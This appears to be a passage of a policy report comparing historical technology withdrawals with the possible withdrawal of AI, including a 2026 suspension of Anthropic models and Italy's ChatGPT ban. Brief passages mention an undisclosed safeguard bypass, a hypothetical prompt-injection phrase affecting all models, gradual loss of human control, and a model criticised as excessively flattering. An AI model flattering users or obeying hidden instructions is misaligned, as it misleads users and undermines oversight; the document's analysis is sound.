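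Bulliet compares the camel with other carriers in an interview in *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia* (Castro and Yazdani, 2023). He imagines a merchant in the year 900 sending a ton of goods a thousand miles from Baghdad to Nishapur, in Iran, a journey of about 50 days.

| Carrier | Load each | Number needed for the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Porters | 60 pounds | 33 |
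| Donkeys | 120 pounds | 16, with four drivers |
| Camels | 350 pounds | 6, with one driver |

The porters and donkeys would also need food that somebody had to carry or buy on the way, whereas camels could graze at night or live off the fat in their humps.

The camel's advantage over the cart depended on free grazing. Bulliet (2012), in *Camels and Deserts*, reports a 1985 study from Pakistan in which the owner of a pack camel earned 12,000 rupees, spent nothing on feed, and spent 1,600 rupees on medicine, harness and the cost of the animal. The researchers suspected that camels could not compete with machines at jobs such as crushing sugar cane if owners had to pay for feed. The places where carts survived support this explanation. People kept using carts in northern Turkey and on Iran's humid Caspian coast, where nobody could breed camels, and in much of Central Asia, where better harnesses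 made wagons more efficient.

Cost does not explain why carts disappeared when they did, since Arabians had domesticated camels at least 3,000 years earlier. Bulliet argues that a new saddle let camel riders fight with long lances, which gave desert nomads enough military power to take over the caravan trade and bring their camels into farming districts where people had relied on carts. Macdonald, who studies ancient Arabia, finds no basis for the claim that the saddle shifted power to the nomads, and thinks their relations with settled people changed little between 100 and 500. If he is right, the camel's price advantage still explains why it replaced the cart, but not why the change took so long.

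Roman roads decayed in the same centuries, and some writers blame this decay for the loss of carts. Bulliet thinks the loss of carts mostly led to the decay of the roads, because people maintain paved roads for wheels. The dry ground of the Middle East suited carts better than the mud of northern Europe, and Turkish herders drove wagons across the steppe without roads.

After carts disappeared, much of what supported them disappeared too. Wagon makers lost their trade, and Arabic and Persian had few words for vehicles or their parts. Painters drew fanciful carts, probably because they had never seen one. Builders laid out streets with steps, right-angled turns and gaps two feet wide. A merchant who wanted to go back to carts in the year 1000 would have needed craftsmen, harness, roads and, in many towns, a different street plan.

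The camel was not better for everyone. Villagers had no wheelbarrows, handcarts or oxcarts, so they could bring home from market only what they or a donkey could carry. Bulliet suspects that they therefore owned less, relative to townspeople, than villagers in Europe or China did. Caravan merchants gained a cheaper way to move goods over long distances, while people making short trips seem to have lost a useful means of transport. Still, the main change was that a cheaper form of transport replaced a costlier one, so the case is weak evidence that a society can give up transport or would choose a costlier method.

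### Cuba without Soviet oil

In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union supplied Cuba with around 13 million tonnes of oil a year on generous terms, and Cuba resold some of it. By 1993, Cuba's oil imports had fallen by more than half. It had also lost its main buyer of sugar and its main source of fertiliser, machinery and spare parts, and its total imports had fallen by about three-quarters. Economic output dropped by roughly a third between 1989 and 1993, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the loss of oil, because so many other supplies failed at the same time.

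Cubans went back to older methods wherever they could. The government bought more than a million bicycles from China. Tractors stood idle for lack of fuel and parts, so farmers more than doubled the number of working oxen. City residents grew vegetables on empty lots. These substitutes helped people travel and grow some food, but they did not make up for the shortages. The food available per person fell from about 2,900 calories a day to about 1,900, and power cuts in Havana could last most of the day. More than 50,000 people developed a disease that damaged their eyesight or nerves, which doctors linked mainly to poor diet.

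The crisis also had some health benefits. Studies of Cuban health by Manuel Franco and colleagues, published in 2007 and 2013, found that adults lost about 5 percent of their weight on average as they ate less and walked and cycled more. Deaths from diabetes fell by about half between 1997 and 2002, and deaths from heart disease by about a third. Other changes may have contributed to these declines, and the weight loss came partly from hunger. Still, the findings suggest that withdrawing a technology can remove some of its harms as well as its benefits.

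Cuba's fuel use recovered when its supply did. Domestic oil production was several times higher in 2000 than in 1990, and in 2000 Venezuela agreed to supply 53,000 barrels a day on favorable terms. Deliveries later rose to around 100,000 barrels a day. Buses returned and many people stopped cycling. By 2010 Cubans had regained the weight they had lost during the shortage, and diabetes was rising again. The country still depended on oil, and when fuel ran short again in the 2020s, it suffered repeated nationwide blackouts.

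Cuba is the only one of these cases in which a society cut back on a modern general-purpose technology without a better substitute. It is therefore the best guide to living through a partial withdrawal, partial because Cuba still burned millions of tonnes of oil even in the worst years. It is a poor precedent for a deliberate exit, because Cubans did not choose the loss and ended it as soon as they could.

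### Technologies that nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a longer list of precedents, covering technologies that governments, companies or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built. Between 31 and 38 countries at least seriously considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most dropped them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

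Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies abandon technologies. People tend to remember the weapons that states built more than the projects they cancelled. Later observers may also assume that a cancelled technology would never have worked, when it was actually cancelled because of a treaty, public pressure or a dispute between departments.

Maas's survey is good evidence that a technology's development is not inevitable, but it contains very little about reversal because most of its examples never reached wide use. His point about forgotten cases is also weaker for technologies that millions of people used, since these leave behind tools, buildings, laws and complaints.

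Only two of the examples in *Paths Untaken* clearly involve a widely adopted technology. One is a "250-year" Tokugawa ban on firearms, which village records contradict. The other is the electric car, which was about as common as its rivals in the United States in the early 1900s, before drivers replaced it with petrol cars. Maas attributes this change to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton adds practical reasons, including the difficulty of maintaining batteries and of driving beyond the electricity network.

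### Which history counts

Two of the strongest cases are more than two centuries old, so they are useful only if modern societies can learn from such distant ones. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas argues that historians and forecasters should not dismiss evidence just because it is premodern. He considers several criteria for which societies count as truly technological, such as monuments, lasting art, military resilience and closeness to the industrial revolution. Each one either excludes societies with impressive technologies or assumes the conclusion. For example, if "civilisation" means any society that developed writing and roads, then all civilisations developed them by definition.

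Maas accepts that we usually learn more from recent societies similar to our own. But change was slower in older societies, so historians can sometimes separate the effects of one invention from those of the next.

The economic historian Robert Heilbroner took the opposing view. In a passage that Maas quotes, he argued that technical change looked more haphazard before capitalism because no "economic force field" guided it. The camel fits his view poorly, since a difference in price seems to have decided the outcome, much as it would today. Maas is right that such cases belong in the evidence, but two features of the modern world reduce the weight they deserve.

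One obstacle is competition between states. Each country may fear that if it gives up a useful technology, it will fall behind rivals that keep it. If ten countries agree to a ban and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to it, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35 percent. The shogunate largely escaped this problem because it ruled the whole country and limited outside contact, though Sendai still broke the rules. No government today has such control over the world. Maas takes the objection seriously but replies that states have shown more restraint than one would expect from their narrow interests. His nuclear examples support this, but they also suggest that restraint is easier when a state gives up a weapon it does not yet have.

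Interdependence also makes a technology harder to give up. A Syrian farmer who stopped using a cart in the year 400 could load the same grain onto a camel, and his plough, well and oven worked as before. Carts also took around three centuries to disappear, long enough for each generation to adjust a little. In Cuba, a shortage of one fuel stopped tractors, buses, power stations and factories within a few years. Interdependence does not make a reversal impossible, but it makes the ease with which people gave up carts weak evidence of how easily they could give up oil or electricity.

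No case passes all four tests.

| Case | Wide use in many activities | Lasting fall | Chosen | No better substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in war, Tokugawa Japan | No, one main use | Yes, about two centuries | Partly, by the shogunate | Yes, but peace removed much of the need |
| Guns in villages, Tokugawa Japan | No, mostly pest control and hunting | No | – | – |
| Civilian guns, Japan after 1945 | No | Yes | Imposed, then kept by choice | Yes |
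| Plough animals, Japan | Yes | Yes, but incomplete | Yes, by households | No, hand labour was cheaper |
| Wheelbarrows, Japan | Never adopted | – | – | – |
| Carts, Middle East | Yes | Yes, over a thousand years | Yes, by users | No, camels were cheaper |
| Oil, Cuba | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Electric cars, United States | No, one main use | Yes, for most of a century | Yes, by buyers | No, drivers preferred petrol cars |
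| Most of Maas's other examples | No, never in wide use | – | Often | Varies |

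## What could be withdrawn if the technology is AI

In June 2026, the American company Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models from every customer within hours of a government order. Many customers switched to another Anthropic model and carried on working, so losing one model did not end their use of AI.

### General-purpose technology or large technical system

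AI has the three features that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used to define a general-purpose technology. Many sectors use it, including transport, telecommunications and medicine. It keeps improving. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test in which the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it within eighteen months. AI also prompts inventions in the fields that use it, such as programs that find and repair security flaws on their own. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, accepts the label and recommends that governments treat AI as infrastructure.

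Vannuccini and Prytkova argued in 2021 that calling AI a general-purpose technology was premature and probably wrong. They saw AI as a large technical system in the making, closer to the internet than to a single invention, because it combines algorithms, computing power, data and a defined problem to work on, which different industries supply. They also noted that most neural networks could do only the task they had been trained for. Their description of AI as a system has held up better than this objection, since one language model can now translate a contract, write a program and explain a blood test.

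The two descriptions are compatible, because electricity is also a general-purpose technology that reaches its users through a large system. The system view is more useful for anyone who wants to withdraw AI, because it draws attention to the parts with few suppliers, such as advanced chips, and the parts available almost everywhere, such as basic algorithms.

AI does less well on Bekar and colleagues' stricter test, that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. For much of what AI does today, the substitute is the person who did the job a few years ago. Most firms could therefore still go back, like a factory owner in 1900 who had bought an electric motor but could still reconnect the steam engine.

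### Occasional use and use that is hard to drop

According to the EU's statistical office, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. About a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used a generative AI tool, but only about 15 percent had used one for work. ChatGPT grew from roughly 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025.

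Such figures combine very different users. A firm that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that screens every payment for fraud with machine learning. The firm could go back to writing its own adverts immediately. If the bank handles 10 million payments a day and a clerk needs one minute to check each, replacing the software would take about 21,000 clerks working eight-hour days. The bank would instead have to let most payments through unchecked or make customers wait.

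Even heavy users may delegate less of their work to AI than expected. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The survey is a year old, and models have improved a lot since. Delegation is also an imperfect measure of dependence, because someone who checks everything the AI produces may still work much more slowly without it.

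### Three acts of withdrawal

People who talk about stopping AI may mean withdrawing one model, halting the development of stronger models, or removing AI from the economy.

| Act | Who has to comply | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing one model | The company that runs it | Its advantage over the next-best model |
| Halting development | A few laboratories and their chip suppliers | Future improvements |
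| Removing AI from the economy | Everyone who runs AI | Whatever AI does better than the older method |

For a government, withdrawing a model or halting development resembles controlling an input that few companies supply. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a small number of firms in the United States and China make the most capable models, and that the two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind them. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which keeps most newcomers out. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Regulators had far more companies to watch when they removed lead from petrol.

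A halt to development would be easier for users to accept, but firms could go on building today's models into their work.

Removing AI altogether would be much closer to giving up computing than to removing a single hazardous product. Machine learning filters spam, plans delivery routes, sharpens phone photographs and turns speech into text, usually inside products that people don't buy as AI. Small models run on ordinary laptops. A government would have to decide which programs count as AI and then enforce that decision on billions of devices, most of whose owners would not know what they were running.

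### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic keeps its models' weights, the numbers they learned in training, on computers it controls, so it can cut off every user at once. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded losing access at 9:59 that evening.

Other companies publish their weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up half a byte, the model is about 1.4 terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive. Moonshot could delete its own copy, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

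The Montreal Protocol could leave existing CFCs in use because refrigerators leaked and the remaining stock ran down. Running an AI model, by contrast, does not use up its weights, and copying them costs almost nothing. The hardware does wear out, though: a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a server with roughly ten or more high-end chips, which typically last three to six years.

Governments could still ban companies from offering a published model as a service, which would end much of its open commercial use. They would have more trouble controlling private copies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to the US attempt to control exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

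Published models are also behind the leading private ones, which gives governments some time. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, and the leading American models completed 28.5. But a government that withdraws a private model because of a dangerous ability may soon find the same ability in a published one.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the national privacy regulator objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data. It returned on 28 April, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Economists could therefore compare Italians with people in countries where the chatbot still worked.

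The best-known result is that Italian programmers published half as many releases (versions of a program ready for others to install) for two working days. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of the same people's work showed no clear change.

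Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it began. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work. Less experienced ones were about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong at the time. In a study Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

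Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found instead that losing ChatGPT during the same ban lowered programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent and their use of languages new to them by 8.4 percent. They compared all 88,022 programmers they could identify on GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Novices lost the most productivity, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that novices did better without ChatGPT.

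Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short to judge, which seems right for projects that take weeks. But a longer comparison gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the result. Even the larger estimate is modest for the loss of a tool that some Italian programmers called essential.

Financial analysts seem to have lost more. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Those in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. According to a summary by the investment company Mirova, the number of forecasts fell by 29 percent.

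An earlier version of the study also looked at share prices. According to a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI returned 8.7 percent less than similar European shares during the ban. Losing one month's work would not explain a gap that large, because a firm worth fifteen times its yearly profit should lose less than 1 percent of its value if it loses an entire month's profit. Investors may have feared a permanent ban, or something else may have been hurting those firms.

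All these studies probably understate what Italians would have lost without AI. The ban covered only ChatGPT, and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians were using privacy tools to get around the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few firms had reorganised their work around it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, was available only to a small group of approved organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

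The government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, which were meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks, among other things. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. Woodward and Rogoyski trace the order to export-control law, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. On 26 June the government let some trusted partners use Mythos again. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls altogether in time for access to begin returning on 1 July.

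Hua used the suspension to test how much programmers gained from the stronger model. She followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used only Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8. Her data were pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project.

| Period | Share of pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days | 82.3% |
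| Suspension | 0.9% |
| Two weeks after its return | 26.9% |

While Fable 5 was suspended, about three-quarters of the group's pull requests named Opus 4.8. The switch made little visible difference, although Fable 5 had scored 80.0 percent on a standard programming test and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2 percent. The share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a plausible range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Each programmer opened about 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after its return.

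The acceptance rate is a crude measure. It was already above 90 percent, so a better model could hardly raise it, and in a sample Hua checked, the programmers had accepted 95 percent of the proposals themselves. The rate also doesn't reflect any time or effort Fable 5 saved. Her result is still good evidence that these programmers could do their usual work with the second-best model, as one would expect after only three days with the best one.

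Woodward and Rogoyski report that firms that had already built the models into their operations stopped in the middle of tasks. Total AI use does not seem to have fallen, though. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 percent between the week of Fable's release and the end of June, and its share fell from 20.7 to 17.6 percent, while total traffic grew (*Quantitative Analysis*, 2026).

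Much of the growth went to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis shows GLM rising from zero to 6.7 percent, but its own daily figures imply that GLM started at nearly 2 percent. Z.ai also released a new version on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price, so GLM might have gained users even without the suspension.

Few programmers returned to Fable 5 right away, partly because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news article from August, reports that the company's revenue growth slowed in June and then recovered, and that its cheaper Opus 5 had overtaken Fable in business spending.

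The order may make the next withdrawal harder. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that America's power to deny other countries its GPS signal led Europe and China to pay for their own navigation satellites. If countries respond to the order by developing their own AI models, a future regulator will have more suppliers to control.

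### What current proposals would do

The June order withdrew particular models. The government has also delayed the release of one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*. The delay disrupted users less than the withdrawal because nobody had yet come to rely on the model. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

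The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, mainly aims to halt development. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill has supporters at leading AI companies but is unlikely to pass Congress. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, the United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

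The bill could also lead to some existing models being withdrawn, depending on how officials read its definition. According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Banning existing models would take away tools people use every day, which is a much bigger step than stopping the next model.

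In March, Sanders had also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it. Existing centres could stay open, so the bill would slow the growth of AI without withdrawing any of it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams contrasts with the superintelligence ban, would only produce voluntary standards for businesses that use AI agents. None of these bills would remove AI from the economy.

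### How dependence could keep a harmful system running

People may keep the legal power to switch off an AI system but be unwilling to do so because too much would stop working. This could happen even if the system did not resist. Organisations hand tasks to AI because it is cheaper or better, and staff lose the skills to do those tasks without it or never learn them. Other systems come to rely on the AI's output. By the time someone discovers a harm, ending the AI's use has become expensive, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

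Suppose an AI system does €10 million of harm a day, and switching it off would cost €50 million a day until the older method was running again. If that took 30 days, switching it off would cost €1.5 billion and would pay off only if the harm would otherwise have lasted more than 150 days. If the skills for the older method had been lost and recovery took two years, the harm would have to last more than ten years. An official who expected a fix within a year or two would then leave the system on, and each year of waiting could make recovery slower. A sector could become stuck with a harmful system in this way, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

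Several writers think dependence on AI could lead to a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. They add that delegating decisions to AI would permanently disempower people only if they also lost every realistic way of taking those decisions back, such as replacement systems and institutions able to change the arrangement. Their analysis is conceptual, and they do not estimate how likely this is.

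Fossil fuels are the best evidence for the mechanism. Governments have known about the harm for decades and have had the authority to restrict the fuels, yet use reached a record in 2025. There is also a small example from AI. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, which critics had called excessively flattering. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) discusses the protest movement that followed, Keep4o, whose members relied on the model for practical tasks and were often emotionally attached to it. OpenAI had complete authority over the model, but it restored it for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

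In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition. They assume that each step makes the next more likely, whereas real societies organise, protest and change course. The superintelligence bill and its supporters inside AI companies fit his description. But opposition can also protect a technology from withdrawal, as Keep4o did, and Jedlička counts people's attachment to AI among the forces that will affect its future.

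People sometimes switch off systems they badly need. Ireland's health service shut down its computers during a 2021 cyberattack because leaving them on looked worse, but in that case the harm was sudden and obvious. Dependence is a more serious obstacle to switching a system off when the harm builds up slowly or falls on people who have no say in the decision.

### A harm that every model shares

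Those who think exit from AI is still possible can point out that adoption is recent, that rival models are close substitutes, and that organisations can keep tested fallbacks. The June withdrawal tested only the claim about substitutes, and under easy conditions, because the order covered just two models.

A flaw shared by every leading model would be a harder case. For example, attackers could discover a phrase that made all of these models obey hidden instructions in the documents they read. This is plausible, since Anthropic conceded in its statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some form of bypass. It also warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

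Switching to a rival would then achieve nothing. Keeping a second supplier ready, as some consultants advised after June, protects a firm against losing one model but leaves it just as dependent on AI, like the Spanish shopper whose three ways to pay all needed electricity. Dropping back a generation to a weaker model, as Fable's users did, might still help if the danger came from an ability that only the strongest models had, but not if the flaw came from the way all language models work.

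Recent adoption is a better defence against a shared flaw, because firms can return to the older method, which is usually a person or an ordinary program and does not have the flaw. Most firms that use AI today employ people who remember working without it. This protection will weaken as those people leave, and companies that started out with AI never had it. No one knows whether a shared harm would be discovered in time. CFCs damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone noticed, and the share of EU firms using AI rose by almost half in a single year.

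Fallbacks can outlast people's memory of how the work was done before AI, but only if they work without AI. A firm that tests its plans by switching off one AI supplier will pass by moving to another, and won't learn about any flaw the two share. To find such flaws, it would have to switch off every model at once, including those inside software it bought from others. The fallback also has to be affordable. A bank couldn't keep 21,000 clerks in reserve to check payments, but it could keep simple fraud rules and a lower limit on transfers, and run on them one day a year to find out what breaks.
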